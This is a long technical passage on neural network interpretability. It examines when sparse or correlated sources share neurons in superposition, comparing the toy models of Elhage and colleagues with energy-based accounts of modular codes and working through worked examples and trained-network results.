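Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics and signal processing, explains why this need not matter for sparse inputs. Suppose at most ten sources are ever active at once. The difference between two different inputs then has at most twenty nonzero entries. If M maps no nonzero difference that sparse to zero, every permitted input has its own activity pattern, from which one can in principle recover the input exactly. Any other input that produces the same pattern has more than ten active sources, so it never occurs.

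The number of dimensions needed for reliable recovery grows roughly as

kp log(1/p),

up to a constant factor, where kp is the average number of active sources. The logarithm reflects the information needed to specify which sources are active. If the constant were 1, this would allow about 22 sources per dimension at p = 0.01 and about 145 at p = 0.001.

Elhage and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on superposition. Compressed-sensing algorithms can search for a sparse input that fits the observed activity, whereas the toy network has only one linear step and a threshold, so it can't recover more than they can. If p stays fixed, adding sources also adds active sources, so the number of sources that fit grows only in proportion to n, even though an n-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles.

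### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain the sharp boundaries by treating a layer's dimensions as a limited resource that the sources share. Their *capacity*, the same quantity as D_i, lies between 0 and 1 for each source, and they prove that the capacities add up to at most n.

Suppose that extra capacity never raises the loss and that the network can divide its capacity budget among the sources in any way. At the best division, moving a little capacity from one source to another can't lower the loss. A little more capacity must therefore reduce the loss by the same amount for every source that has a fraction of a dimension. A source gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less than this, and a full dimension if the last small amount still reduces it by more.

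Sources can end up with a fraction of a dimension when capacity has diminishing returns, because it is then better to spread capacity over many sources. If returns increase instead, half a dimension is worth less than half as much as a whole one, so the best division gives each source either a whole dimension or none, and superposition doesn't occur.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that has to compute something, rather than only store its input. Its target is a weighted sum of squares, v₁s₁² + … + v_ks_k², and it has only n squaring units with which to produce it. For independent sources scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

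(κ − 1) × the sum over i of (|M_i|² − v_i)² + 2 × the sum over i ≠ j of (M_i·M_j)².

These are again a benefit term and an interference term. Here κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a source, which is large when rare, large values supply most of the variance. For a source that is uniform around zero when active, κ = 9/(5p). The benefit term therefore gains weight as sources become sparser, while the weight on the interference term stays at 2.

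Superposition requires κ > 3, which for these sources means p below 0.6. In an example with six sources and three dimensions, five of the sources are equally important. At p = 0.1, the sixth source gets its own dimension if it is at least 2.1 times as important as each of the others. The network does not represent it if it is less than 0.18 times as important, and between these limits it shares dimensions with other sources. At p = 0.01, the limits are about 2.5 and 0.02. At p = 0.6, they meet at 1, so the sixth source goes from not being represented to having its own dimension as soon as it becomes the most important.

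In simulations with squaring, ReLU and GELU units (a GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU), dense sources again jumped between 0 and 1 and sparse ones shared, both in this task and in the compression task of Elhage and colleagues. One difference was that, with six sources in three dimensions, the compression network put even a source orders of magnitude more important than the others into superposition, which the computing network never did.

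Scherlis and colleagues also describe every M that uses the whole budget. In each such M, the sources fall into blocks at right angles to one another, and a source interferes only with others in its block. The compression network tends to form many small blocks, such as opposite pairs, while the squaring network puts all its shared sources into one large block. With small blocks, one can choose axes that each mix only a few sources, but in a large block each source spreads over many axes, however one chooses them.

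A source with capacity 1 has a direction to itself, but that direction may involve several neurons, as in the rotated code of the first section.

### Partial and full representation

The neat polygons come from networks with few active sources. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, instead trained the same toy model on 10,000 equally important sources, about 50 of which were active at a time, and varied the width n of the compressed layer.

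In narrow layers, the sources split into two groups even though nothing in the data distinguished them. The represented sources had columns of substantial length, and the rest had columns close to zero. As Guo and colleagues widened the layer, more sources were represented, until every source had a column of nearly the same length. They call the two phases partial and full representation. In both phases, the represented sources outnumbered the dimensions, so they had to share dimensions even when the network dropped most of the sources.

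The transition follows from the same two kinds of error as in the one-dimension example. Dropping a source adds an error of about p times the average square of its active value, at any width. Representing a source adds error through interference from the other active sources, which falls as 1/n because wider layers have more room for directions that are nearly at right angles. When the layer is wide enough, representing every source gives the lower error. Guo and colleagues derive that the critical width grows as kp log(1/p), the same expression as in compressed sensing, and their trained networks match this prediction. With 10,000 sources and 50 active, the transition occurs at roughly 265 dimensions by their leading-order formula, or 38 sources per dimension.

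In this formula, the critical width is twice the width at which representing a source and dropping it give the same loss. Each additional source also interferes with all those already represented, so the network must be wider before including the last few lowers the loss.

Below the critical width, the loss comes mainly from dropped sources. It grows in proportion to the number of active sources and declines only slowly as the layer gets wider. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from interference. It then grows roughly with the square of the number of active sources and halves when the width doubles.

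When Guo and colleagues made some sources more frequent than others, the network represented the frequent ones first and gave them more capacity. This lowered the loss, but the layer had to be wider to represent every source because the rarest ones came last.

The theory approximates interference as Gaussian noise and applies when many sources are active but make up a small fraction of the total. Guo and colleagues also gave all sources the same importance. Elhage and colleagues think it is more realistic for the importance of sources to fall towards zero, which would presumably make full representation harder to reach.

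### When the hidden layer has neurons

None of these compressed layers has a ReLU of its own, so their results concern directions. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

z = ReLU(Ms), ŝ = ReLU(Mᵀz + c).

The layer now has neurons, and each can be classed as pure or mixed. They trained this version with five neurons and ten sources of decreasing importance. These networks were hard to optimise, so they trained 1,000 at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss. The results therefore describe the best codes they found, although typical networks often came close.

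| Activity probability p | Pure neurons | Mixed neurons | Sources represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the top row, there are twice as many sources as neurons, but the code is still modular because the network drops five of the sources. A shortage of neurons therefore doesn't produce mixed neurons by itself. They appear when the sources are sparse enough that sharing neurons gives a lower loss than dropping sources. As sparsity increases, the most important sources are the last to share their neurons.

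The mixed codes are orderly. When two neurons represent three sources, one source activates the first neuron, another activates the second, and the third activates both. In the bottom row, each source corresponds to one of the ten possible pairs of the five neurons.

A weakness of this version is that the network only has to copy its input. The hidden ReLU makes copying harder, so the network learns to avoid its effect. One way is to raise the baselines, as the first section mentioned. If the baselines can't be adjusted but there are enough sources, the network can imitate a baseline by averaging over many of them.

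Elhage and colleagues therefore switched to a task that requires the hidden ReLU: outputting the absolute value of every source. Active sources were now distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, and the input and output weights no longer had to match. Two neurons can compute an absolute value, since |s| = ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), the same split into ON and OFF neurons as in the energy account. With three sources and six neurons, the trained network learned exactly this solution.

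They then gave the network 100 sources and 40 neurons, with each source 0.8 times as important as the one before. Every neuron was pure when the sources were always active, and also at p = 0.3. At p = 0.1 a few neurons were slightly mixed. At p = 0.03 a few were highly mixed and represented low-importance sources. More neurons became mixed as p fell further, and at p = 0.001 all 40 were highly mixed.

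Mixing started late partly because importance falls steeply from source to source. At two neurons per source, 40 pure neurons can serve the 20 most important sources, and the other 80 account for only about 1 per cent of the total importance. There was little to gain from including them until sharing neurons did very little harm. With a flatter importance curve, mixing would probably begin at a higher p.

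At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one source and small weights for others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would probably call it pure, because the other sources show up mainly in its weaker activity.

Sharing in these networks could also be lopsided. In one recurring pattern, a neuron receives one source with weight 2 and another with weight −1/2, and its output weights are 1/2 for the first source and 2 for the second. If only the first source is active, with value 1, the neuron's activity is 2, so the first read-out is correct at 1 but the second gets a false signal of 4. If only the second source is active, with value −1, the activity is 1/2, so the second read-out is correct and the first gets a false signal of 1/4. Nearly all the interference therefore falls on the second read-out. A separate neuron subtracts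 from that read-out whenever the first source is positive, which pushes the false signal below zero, and the output ReLU removes it.

The experiment shows that training can produce mixed codes for a nonlinear computation, at least when the computation handles each source separately. It doesn't measure how much sharing improves performance. As Elhage and colleagues note, making the sources sparser also changes the task, so the losses of networks trained at different values of p aren't comparable.

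## What the energy account implies when neurons run short

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues had fewer neurons than sources, but no penalty on activity. The energy account includes such a penalty but assumes that there are enough neurons. A layer could easily have both a penalty on activity and more sources than neurons, as well as neurons whose activity can't go below zero.

The energy theorems don't predict mixed neurons when k > n, so they don't support joining the two accounts at k = n, with pure neurons on one side and mixed neurons on the other. The theorems that require the layer to represent every source no longer apply when k > n, and the best code then depends on which of their requirements we relax.

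### Where the theorems stop

Theorem 1 of Whittington and colleagues sets no minimum number of neurons, so it still holds for one neuron and a hundred sources. But a single neuron that responds to only one source satisfies the theorem, even if the other ninety-nine sources are not encoded.

Theorem 2 does require the layer to represent every source, but it assumes at least as many neurons as sources. In *Range, not Independence*, Dorrell and colleagues assume strictly more neurons than sources. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, they make the still stronger assumption that there are more neurons than data points, because the convexity argument combines two codes by placing scaled copies of both sets of neurons side by side, and the combined code can need more neurons than either original code.

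They list this as a limitation and suggest two ways around it. If the best code for an unlimited supply of neurons uses only a few, it is also the best code for any layer with at least that many. An optimal modular code can use just one neuron per source, so this argument lowers the requirement to n = k, but no further.

They also suggest, but leave to future work, replacing the limit on neurons with a limit on the sum of the singular values of the dot-product matrix. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so that sum equals its trace, which is the total activity energy over the dataset. The objective already penalises this energy. A network could also meet any such limit without using fewer neurons, by shrinking its activities and enlarging its read-out weights. On its own, then, this replacement would not reproduce a shortage of neurons.

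The proofs assume that n is at least k, and exact linear read-out of k freely varying sources requires it. The first section showed this for linear codes, and making the code nonlinear doesn't help, because a linear read-out of n neurons can only produce points on a flat surface with at most n dimensions, while k independent sources vary in k dimensions. The exceptions are sources that obey an exact linear relation, such as a third source that always equals the sum of two others, because they vary in fewer than k dimensions.

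In the same picture, if k independent sources each have variance σ² and their errors count equally, a linear read-out of n neurons has a total squared error of at least (k − n)σ².

So when k > n, no code meets the conditions of Theorem 2 or the later theorems, and they imply nothing about which code is best. We also can't assume that neurons will mix sources. When Elhage and colleagues gave five neurons ten dense sources, each neuron encoded a single source and the network dropped the other five.

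In the remark mentioned in the first section, Whittington and colleagues require a neuron for each concept, but "only for ones that are explicitly read-out". They add that each of those concepts needs a neuron even if the code isn't modular. This is true if the read-out is linear and exact, but not if it has a threshold, because one neuron in the opposed code from the first section reports two sources.

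This leaves three requirements to relax. The layer can report fewer sources, keep a linear read-out and accept some error, or apply a ReLU to the read-out.

### Fewer sources, or a linear read-out with errors

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 10,000 sources vary in the data, but later layers use only 800 of those sources. The layer isn't short of neurons, because it only needs to encode the 800, however many others vary. Any weight on an unused source would add variance to a neuron and raise the baseline that keeps its activity nonnegative, which uses more energy without improving the read-out. The lowest-energy linear code therefore ignores the other 9,200 sources. Theorem 2 then applies to the 800, so the code is modular for them.

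The case is harder when all k sources matter equally. A linear read-out can reach the smallest possible error, (k − n)σ², if n of the sources get a neuron each and the network drops the others, but mixed codes can reach it too. Take two sources, each uniform on [−1, 1], and one neuron. If the neuron encodes s₁ and the read-out's estimate of s₂ is always zero, the squared error is the variance of s₂, which is 1/3. If the neuron instead encodes (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and the read-out's estimate of each source is (s₁ + s₂)/2, the squared error is also 1/3.

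Accuracy alone therefore doesn't favour pure neurons. Elhage and colleagues saw this in networks with 400 equally important sources. When the sources were always active, the networks represented arbitrary directions rather than individual sources.

In the two-source example, a neuron that encodes only s₁ and a neuron that blends both sources give the same error and the same sum of squared read-out weights, but under the energy account the blended neuron uses 75 per cent more energy. It needs a baseline of √2 and uses 2.33 units, while the neuron that encodes s₁ needs a baseline of 1 and uses 1.33 units.

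The proof of Theorem 2 extends this to any number of independent sources with the same variance and range. Among the linear codes that reach the smallest possible error, with squared read-out weights that add up to K, the activity energy is at least

(σ² + a²)n²/K + the same cross terms as before.

A code reaches the lowest value only if the cross terms vanish, so each neuron must encode a single source. The n neurons must also encode n different sources, or the error would be larger. The best code is therefore modular and drops k − n sources completely.

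The outcome is similar if the network instead minimises a weighted sum of error, activity energy and squared read-out weights. The network reproduces the sources it keeps at slightly reduced strength, and drops them too if the penalty is large enough, but mixing never lowers the weighted sum for these sources.

The counterexample that disproved the original version of Theorem 2 fails when there are fewer neurons than sources. It relied on activity that the read-out ignores, but a linear read-out must use all n dimensions of the activity to reach the smallest error with n neurons. Every neuron must therefore be a linear function of the sources. This holds only if accuracy takes priority over saving energy. A network that gives up some accuracy to save energy might still use thresholds, for example by assigning two neurons to the positive and negative parts of one source and dropping another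 source.

When the sources differ in importance, a linear network keeps the most important ones, as the previous section explained. Elhage and colleagues note that a well-optimised linear network finds the same solution whether the sources are dense or sparse. Sharing neurons therefore requires a threshold in the read-out as well as sparse sources.

A dropped source doesn't prove a shortage of neurons, either. Whittington and colleagues note that one of their image models scored high for separation on dSprites but had dropped a dimension, apparently one of the five factors behind the images. The model's compressed layer had ten neurons, enough for one per factor.

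### The price of sharing when neurons can't go below zero

With a ReLU on the read-out, two sparse sources can share one dimension by pushing its activity in opposite directions. But the code z = s₁ − s₂ is negative whenever only the second source is active, which a nonnegative neuron can't be. It needs a baseline:

z = 1 + s₁ − s₂,

with the read-outs ReLU(z − 1) and ReLU(1 − z).

If both sources are independent and equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the shared neuron's average squared activity is 1 + 2p(1 − p). Two separate neurons use 2p in total. At p = 0.01, the shared neuron uses 1.0198 units and the separate ones 0.02, so sharing uses about 51 times as much energy. The ratio is about 6 at p = 0.1 and about 500 at p = 0.001. It rises as p falls because the shared neuron's baseline uses energy on every input, including the 98 per cent on which neither source is active when p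 = 0.01.

A layer that is short of neurons may not have two available, so it is fairer to compare the opposed code with a single neuron that encodes s₁ and drops s₂. The single neuron uses 0.01 units of energy. The opposed code uses about 1.01 units more and lowers the squared error by about 0.0097. At this scale of activity, the opposed code is worth using only if a unit of energy adds less than about a hundredth as much to the training loss as a unit of squared error.

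No other placement of the activity levels would let the neuron rest at zero. Each read-out is a ReLU applied to one number, so it is zero on one side of some level and nonzero on the other. For the first read-out to respond to s₁ alone, the activity for s₁ must lie on one side of both the resting level and the activity for s₂. For the second to respond to s₂ alone, the activity for s₂ must lie on the opposite side of both the resting level and the activity for s₁. The resting level must therefore lie between the activities for s₁ and s₂, and so above zero.

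Sources that push a neuron in the same direction take far less energy to combine. The neuron z = s₁ + s₂ can rest at zero. Its average squared activity is 2p + 2p², which is higher than the total for two separate neurons by only a fraction p, or 1 per cent at p = 0.01. It uses extra energy only when both sources are active. Its activity is then 2, so its squared activity is 4, compared with a total of 2 for two separate neurons.

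In *Range, not Independence*, Dorrell and colleagues base their condition for modular codes on a comparison between the energy of a mixed neuron and that of pure neurons with the same weights. If a neuron gives two of these sources weights of equal size w, mixing uses 2p²w² more energy when the weights have the same sign and (1 − 2p²)w² more when their signs differ. At p = 0.01, these differences are 0.0002w² and 0.9998w². The condition depends only on whether the difference is positive, so it predicts a modular code in both cases. That prediction is right when neurons are plentiful and mixing has no benefit. But when neurons are short, mixing can let the network represent more sources, which easily justifies using an extra 0.0002w² of energy.

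This low-energy form of mixing requires sources that are never negative. Theorem 1 assumes that each source ranges from −a to a, and its cross terms depend on a² however rarely the sources are active. Suppose two such sources are active on 1 per cent of inputs and uniform between −1 and 1 when active. The aligned linear code uses 2.01 units of energy and the code rotated by 45 degrees uses 4.01. A network can avoid the baselines by splitting each source into its positive and negative parts, which gives it sources that are never negative and take little energy to combine. But this doubles the number of sources in a layer that already had too few neurons.

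Another problem with z = s₁ + s₂ is that the read-out can't determine which source is active when the activity is 1. Sources that push in the same direction therefore have to share more than one neuron, so that each source has its own pattern of activity.

### Six sources on four neurons

Four neurons form six different pairs, so they can give each of six sources its own pair. Let the sources be independent, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Each source activates both neurons of its pair with weight 1/√2, so its column w has length 1. No activity is ever negative and no neuron needs a baseline. The read-out for each source is

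ŝ = ReLU(2w·z − 1).

Each source shares one neuron with four of the others and none with the fifth. If t of those four are active, w·z = s + t/2, and the read-out is ReLU(2s + t − 1).

When only one source is active, its read-out is 2 − 1 = 1. The four sources that share a neuron with it have a read-out of 1 − 1 = 0, and the remaining one has a read-out of ReLU(−1) = 0. The code is therefore exact when at most one source is active.

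With two active sources, its total squared error is always 4. If their pairs share a neuron, both active sources read as 2 instead of 1, and two absent sources read as 1. If their pairs share no neuron, the active sources read correctly, but all four neurons are equally active and the four absent sources read as 1.

There are 15 ways to choose two sources out of six, each with probability close to p² when p is small, so the expected error is about 60p². With three or more active sources included, it is

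60p² + 60p³ − 30p⁴ + 6p⁵.

An alternative to sharing is to give four of the sources a neuron each and drop the other two. The expected error is then 2p(1 − p), as long as the read-out outputs the average value for each dropped source. Sharing has the lower error when p is below about 0.031. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.006 for sharing and 0.020 for dedicated neurons.

The improvement comes entirely from the threshold. If the best linear read-out replaces the ReLU and the activities stay the same, the error of the shared code rises to 2p(1 − p), the same as the error with dedicated neurons.

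The shared code uses more activity energy than the dedicated neurons: 6p + 12p² against 4p, or 0.061 against 0.040 at p = 0.01. Nearly all the difference comes from representing six sources instead of four. Six dedicated neurons, if the layer had them, would use 0.060, so the overlap between pairs adds only 2 per cent.

The shared code's read-out raises the penalty more than its activity does. It has to separate a match of 1 from a match of 1/2, so it needs larger weights, whose squares add up to 24, compared with 4 for the dedicated neurons. The energy account penalises both weights and activity, and a network can trade one for the other by rescaling. With the best scaling, the combined penalty is proportional to the square root of the activity energy times the sum of squared weights, which makes it about three times as high for the shared code. At p = 0.01, sharing still has the lower total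 loss if the penalty on the dedicated code is less than about a third of that code's error.

Damage to a neuron also affects the shared code more. Silencing one of its neurons loses three sources, because each neuron belongs to three pairs, while silencing a dedicated neuron loses only one. Both layers can then still signal three sources, so damage to one neuron removes the whole advantage of sharing.

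These are two codes chosen because they are easy to calculate, and neither is a proven optimum. It isn't hard to find a better way for six sources to share four neurons. Divide the sources into two groups of three and give each group two neurons, with

z₁ = s₁ + s₃, z₂ = s₂ + s₃,

and the read-outs ReLU(z₁ − z₂), ReLU(z₂ − z₁) and ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1). This is also exact when only one source is active. When two sources in the same group are active, the squared error is 3 for s₁ with s₂, and 1 for either of them with s₃. Sources in different groups never interfere. The expected error for all six sources is therefore only about 10p², and this code has a lower error than the dedicated neurons whenever p is below about 0.16.

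| Code at p = 0.01 | Expected error | Activity energy | Sum of squared read-out weights | Sources lost with one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four dedicated neurons, two sources dropped | 0.0198 | 0.0400 | 4 | 1 |
| One pair of neurons per source | 0.0061 | 0.0612 | 24 | 3 |
| Two groups of three sources | 0.0010 | 0.0808 | 12 | 2 |

The grouped code uses more activity energy than the paired code as written, but its smaller read-out weights make up for this. With the best scaling, its combined penalty is about 19 per cent lower.

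The paired code's one advantage is that it can hold many more sources in a larger layer. Groups of this kind never fit more than 1.5 sources per neuron, while n neurons form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. But using every pair requires very sparse sources. The paired code has a lower error than dedicated neurons only when p is below about 0.022 for ten sources on five neurons, or below about 0.0055 for 45 sources on ten neurons. At both thresholds, the average number of active sources is between 0.2 and 0.25, so this code works only if two sources are rarely active together. With less sparse sources, a layer would work better if it represented fewer of them and each interfered with fewer others.

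### Trained networks with too few nonnegative neurons

Elhage and colleagues came close to testing this case when they added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model. The model had five nonnegative neurons for ten sources and a read-out with a threshold, and it lacked only the energy penalty.

The trained codes described in the previous section resemble the ones above. Training produced one group of the grouped code for three sources on two neurons, and the paired code for ten sources on five neurons. At p = 0.12, one neuron was pure and the other four represented six sources. One of those four distinguished the three more important sources from the three less important ones. Each more important source used two of the remaining three neurons, and each less important source used one. If the distinguishing neuron was active for the less important sources, each of the six sources had its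 own pair of neurons, as in the worked example.

The sparsity levels at which these codes appeared are not directly comparable with the thresholds calculated here. In the experiment, the sources took values between 0 and 1, each source was less important than the one before, and the read-out had to reuse the first layer's weights.

An energy penalty would probably affect these networks' baselines most. The toy networks raised their baselines when they could, to get around the hidden ReLU. That model did not penalize this, but under the energy account it would take a lot of energy. In the paired code at p = 0.01, a baseline of about 0.1 on each of the four neurons would double the activity energy, even though a single active source raises a neuron by 0.71. With a penalty on activity, we should expect the neurons to stay near zero when no source is active, and sparse sources to share neurons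 by pushing them in the same direction rather than in opposite directions.

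## Which sources end up sharing neurons

When a layer has too few neurons, some sources may have to share them, but the shortage alone doesn't determine which ones. The sources that share might be two people who are almost never mentioned in the same text, or two words that usually appear together. The energy account and the toy model of Elhage and colleagues seem to disagree about this. In the energy account, it matters whether two sources can ever take extreme values on the same input, while in the toy model it matters how often they are active together.

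### Whether extreme values can coincide

The theorems of Whittington and colleagues assume independent sources, but real variables are seldom independent. In *Range, not Independence*, Dorrell and colleagues replaced this assumption with an exact condition. It applies to any finite dataset, as long as the layer has more neurons than sources and a linear read-out recovers every source exactly.

The condition for two sources to share a neuron again comes from comparing baselines. Independent sources can all take their most unfavourable values on the same input, so a neuron that mixes them needs a large baseline. If the lowest values of w₁s₁ and w₂s₂ never occur together in the data, a smaller baseline is enough, and a mixed neuron may use less energy than two pure ones.

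For two sources with their means subtracted, mixing costs extra activity energy when

(min of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ × cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ × min of s₁)² + (w₂ × min of s₂)².

Each minimum is taken over the whole dataset, and each source's sign is chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. With more sources, every pair adds a covariance term. The theorem is that the best code is modular if and only if the inequality holds for every set of weights that mixes sources. The strength of the weight penalty doesn't matter, because the columns of a modular code are at right angles, which minimizes the read-out weight.

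For example, suppose two sources are spread evenly over a square from −1 to 1, with all four corners cut off along the lines |s₁| + |s₂| = c. The sources stay uncorrelated, and each still ranges from −1 to 1. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the left side of the inequality is c² and the right side is 2, so the code stays modular while c is above 1.41. At c = 1.41, the cuts remove about 17 per cent of the square, and if they go any deeper, a mixed code uses less energy.

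Dorrell and colleagues prove that sources whose extreme values occur in every combination get separate neurons, however strongly the sources are correlated.

Since only extreme points set the baselines, a single data point can decide whether the best code contains mixed neurons. Dorrell and colleagues showed this in an experiment with two datasets that differed by one point. With the point included, every neuron's weights lay along a source axis. Without it, the data no longer enclosed the ellipse in their geometric version of the condition, and the best code contained mixed neurons. They later extended this condition to sources that overlap in the data.

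Across many generated datasets, the inequalities correctly predicted which codes were modular. Larger violations generally meant more mixing, measured by how far the most mixed neuron's weights lay from the nearest source axis. A measure of statistical dependence between the sources did not predict modularity.

The theorem covers linear codes, but nonlinear networks showed the same trends. One network was given images with a single lit pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. With a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, the hidden layer represented these two variables in separate neurons when they were independent. Removing corner combinations of the variables made the neurons increasingly mixed, but removing the diagonal did not. Adding correlations while keeping the full range caused less mixing than removing corners, even when both changes created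 the same amount of statistical dependence. An autoencoder trained on the sources and an image model with a quantised code behaved similarly.

Dorrell and colleagues tested rare combinations more clearly by training linear recurrent networks to track an animal's position and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the others it was in one of two fixed places. The code stayed modular as the proportion of rooms with fixed rewards rose. Neurons became mixed only when every room had fixed rewards, so that some combinations of position and reward never occurred.

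### How often they coincide

Now let both sources be binary. Each is active with probability p < 1/2, and both are active together with probability q < p.

If a neuron gives both sources positive weights, its value is lowest when neither is active. The covariance is q − p², and substituting these values makes the left side of the inequality exceed the right by 2w₁w₂q. The inequality therefore holds when q is above zero and is an equality when q is zero. For every other combination of signs, it also holds when q is above zero. So activity energy strictly favours separate neurons exactly when the two sources are sometimes active together.

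The difference in energy can still be tiny. A neuron that gives both sources the same positive weight uses more energy than two pure neurons by a fraction q/p, the probability that one source is active given that the other is. For independent sources this fraction is p, as in the previous section. If two sources with p = 0.01 are both active on one input in a million, the difference is 0.01 per cent, and the theorem still gives a modular code.

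The toy model's loss averages errors over the data, so it depends on q. In the earlier example of two sources in one dimension, the expected error for opposite directions becomes 2q instead of 2p², while dropping one source still gives p(1 − p). If the sources point in the same direction, each read-out can equal half the number of active sources. This is exact unless only one source is active, and the expected error is p − q.

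| Co-activation probability q, with p = 0.1 | Extra activity energy of a shared neuron | Error, opposite directions | Error, same direction | Error, one source dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never together) | 0% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 (independent) | 10% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 (always together) | 100% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.09 |

For simplicity, the shared codes in the table have no offsets. Without offsets, and when p is below 1/3, opposite directions give the lowest error if q is below p/3, and the same direction gives the lowest error if q is above p/3.

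The extra energy and the error from opposite directions both grow in proportion to q. The accounts differ because even a tiny penalty rules out sharing when neurons are plentiful but hardly matters when they are scarce (see the previous section).

### Correlated sources in trained networks

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model on correlated and anticorrelated sources. In a correlated set, the sources were either all zero or all nonzero on each input, though their nonzero values varied independently. They compare this to how fur, ears and eyes appear together in pictures of animals. In an anticorrelated set, at most one source was nonzero on each input.

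With two correlated pairs of sources in two dimensions, the networks placed the two members of each pair at right angles. Each source then shared its dimension with a source from the other pair, which was active at the same time less often than its own partner was. With two anticorrelated pairs, the networks placed the members of each pair in opposite directions. In that arrangement, a ReLU on the output removes all interference between sources that are never active together.

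Three correlated pairs can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions, so the networks arranged the six directions in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. Elhage and colleagues note that six independent sources would not form such a hexagon. If two sources are usually active together, a positive false signal does less harm than a negative one, because the other source is probably active too.

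Some pairs merged completely. When a network had room for only one of two correlated sources a and b, it represented (a + b)/√2 and lost the difference between them. In the experiment with three pairs, no pair merged when p was below about 0.05, one merged between about 0.05 and 0.15, two between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three from about 0.25. Denser sources interfere with the other pairs more often, so using fewer directions becomes better.

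Larger networks represented correlated sources with little overlap when there were enough dimensions. With two sets of ten correlated sources in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly at right angles, and the overlap was between the sets. If real networks do the same, the sources active in one kind of input might hardly be in superposition with one another, even though the layer as a whole represents more sources than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that methods such as principal component analysis might then be valid when applied to only that kind of input.

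These experiments again concern directions rather than neurons, but they bear on the practical question, raised by Elhage and colleagues, of whether researchers can detect mixed neurons by comparing networks. Comparison would work if training grouped sources at random, because the groupings would differ between networks. If correlations determine the groups, the same mixtures could recur across networks.

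*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared ten networks, trained from different random seeds, by correlating the angles between their class directions. A score of 1 would mean that the classes were arranged the same way relative to one another in every network. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the average score was 0.17 with uncorrelated inputs, 0.25 with inputs correlated in pairs and 0.80 with a global correlation structure. For six classes in two dimensions, the scores were 0.18, 0.47 and 0.92. Input correlations can therefore make the geometry much more repeatable, which weakens the case for detecting mixtures by how they vary between networks.

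Text provides more realistic correlations. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied networks that compress bags of words from internet text, which record the words that occur but not their order. The networks arranged words by how they occur together, so interference between words that were both present strengthened the correct signals, while ReLUs still prevented false positives. The same-direction code for two binary sources is a small example of this, because each read-out is 1/2 when its source is active alone and 1 when both are.

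*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes structural interference, which arises because concepts are related, from incidental interference. In its example, the directions for the moves in a hand game interfere with one another, as do the directions for the sides of a coin, but the two sets don't interfere with each other. The toy model produces the same pattern for anticorrelated sets. Overlap between two sources may therefore reflect a relation between them as well as a shortage of neurons.

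### Sources that are never active together

Mutually exclusive sources are the easiest to pack into a few neurons. In the previous section's code for six sources on four neurons, each source activates a different pair of neurons. This code is exact whenever at most one source is active, which is always the case for mutually exclusive sources.

When every pair of sources has co-activation probability q, the code uses 6p + 12q units of activity energy, while six dedicated neurons would use 6p. The extra 12q also disappears when q = 0, meaning that no two sources are ever active together.

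Mutually exclusive sources don't need to be very sparse to share neurons. Sparsity helps sharing by making it rare for two sources to be active at once, and mutually exclusive sources never are. With independent sources, this code had a lower error than four dedicated neurons only when p, the probability that a source is active, was below about 0.031. If exactly one of the six sources is active on every input, p is 1/6 and the code still makes no errors.

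With enough neurons, though, each neuron still responds to at most one category in every code with the least activity energy. Whittington and colleagues prove this for equally likely categories, exactly one of which is active on each input. The other assumptions match those of their Theorem 2, except that the read-out has no offset.

The proof differs from the one for independent sources. If only one category is active at a time, the activity vector is that category's column of M. Its entries must be nonnegative, and no baseline is needed. The activity energy depends only on the lengths of the columns, so overlap between them doesn't directly increase it. But overlap makes the categories harder to tell apart, because a linear read-out needs larger weights to separate columns that point in similar directions. The weights are smallest when the columns are at right angles, and nonnegative columns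 can be at right angles only if no two use the same neuron.

This theorem also requires at least one neuron per category, so it does not apply to the six-source code when only four neurons are available. When six are available, the code's combined penalty on activity and read-out weights, after the best scaling, is twice that of dedicated neurons, because its squared read-out weights add up to 24 rather than 6.

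Whittington and colleagues tested the theorem with an autoencoder that had ten neurons in its compressed layer and six data vectors, one for each category. The categories separated when the autoencoder was trained with all the constraints, and also when it was trained with a sparsity penalty instead. The same kind of penalty had failed to separate their six independent sources. This difference fits the arithmetic in the first section, because when only one column is active at a time, the sum of absolute activities is smallest if that column lies along a single axis.

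Exclusive sources differ slightly from categories if they can all be inactive at once. For two such sources, the inequality of Dorrell and colleagues allows a tie in activity energy at q = 0, and the read-out weights then favour separate neurons if p is below 1/4. If p is above 1/4, adding a neuron that is active only when both sources are inactive saves energy. This neuron counts as mixed because it depends on both sources. It would count as pure if "neither" were a third category, so whether this code is modular depends on what we choose as the sources.

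### When the read-out can make errors

Requiring exact read-out gives a one-in-a-million combination the same weight as a common one. In an appendix, Dorrell and colleagues relaxed this requirement. They used a dataset of the four corners of a square, with one corner at a probability of 0.01 and each of the others at 0.33. When the penalty on error was high enough, the network reproduced all four points and its code was modular. With a lower penalty, there was some reconstruction error and the neurons mixed the sources. They explain that a network may fail to reproduce a very unlikely point because this saves energy.

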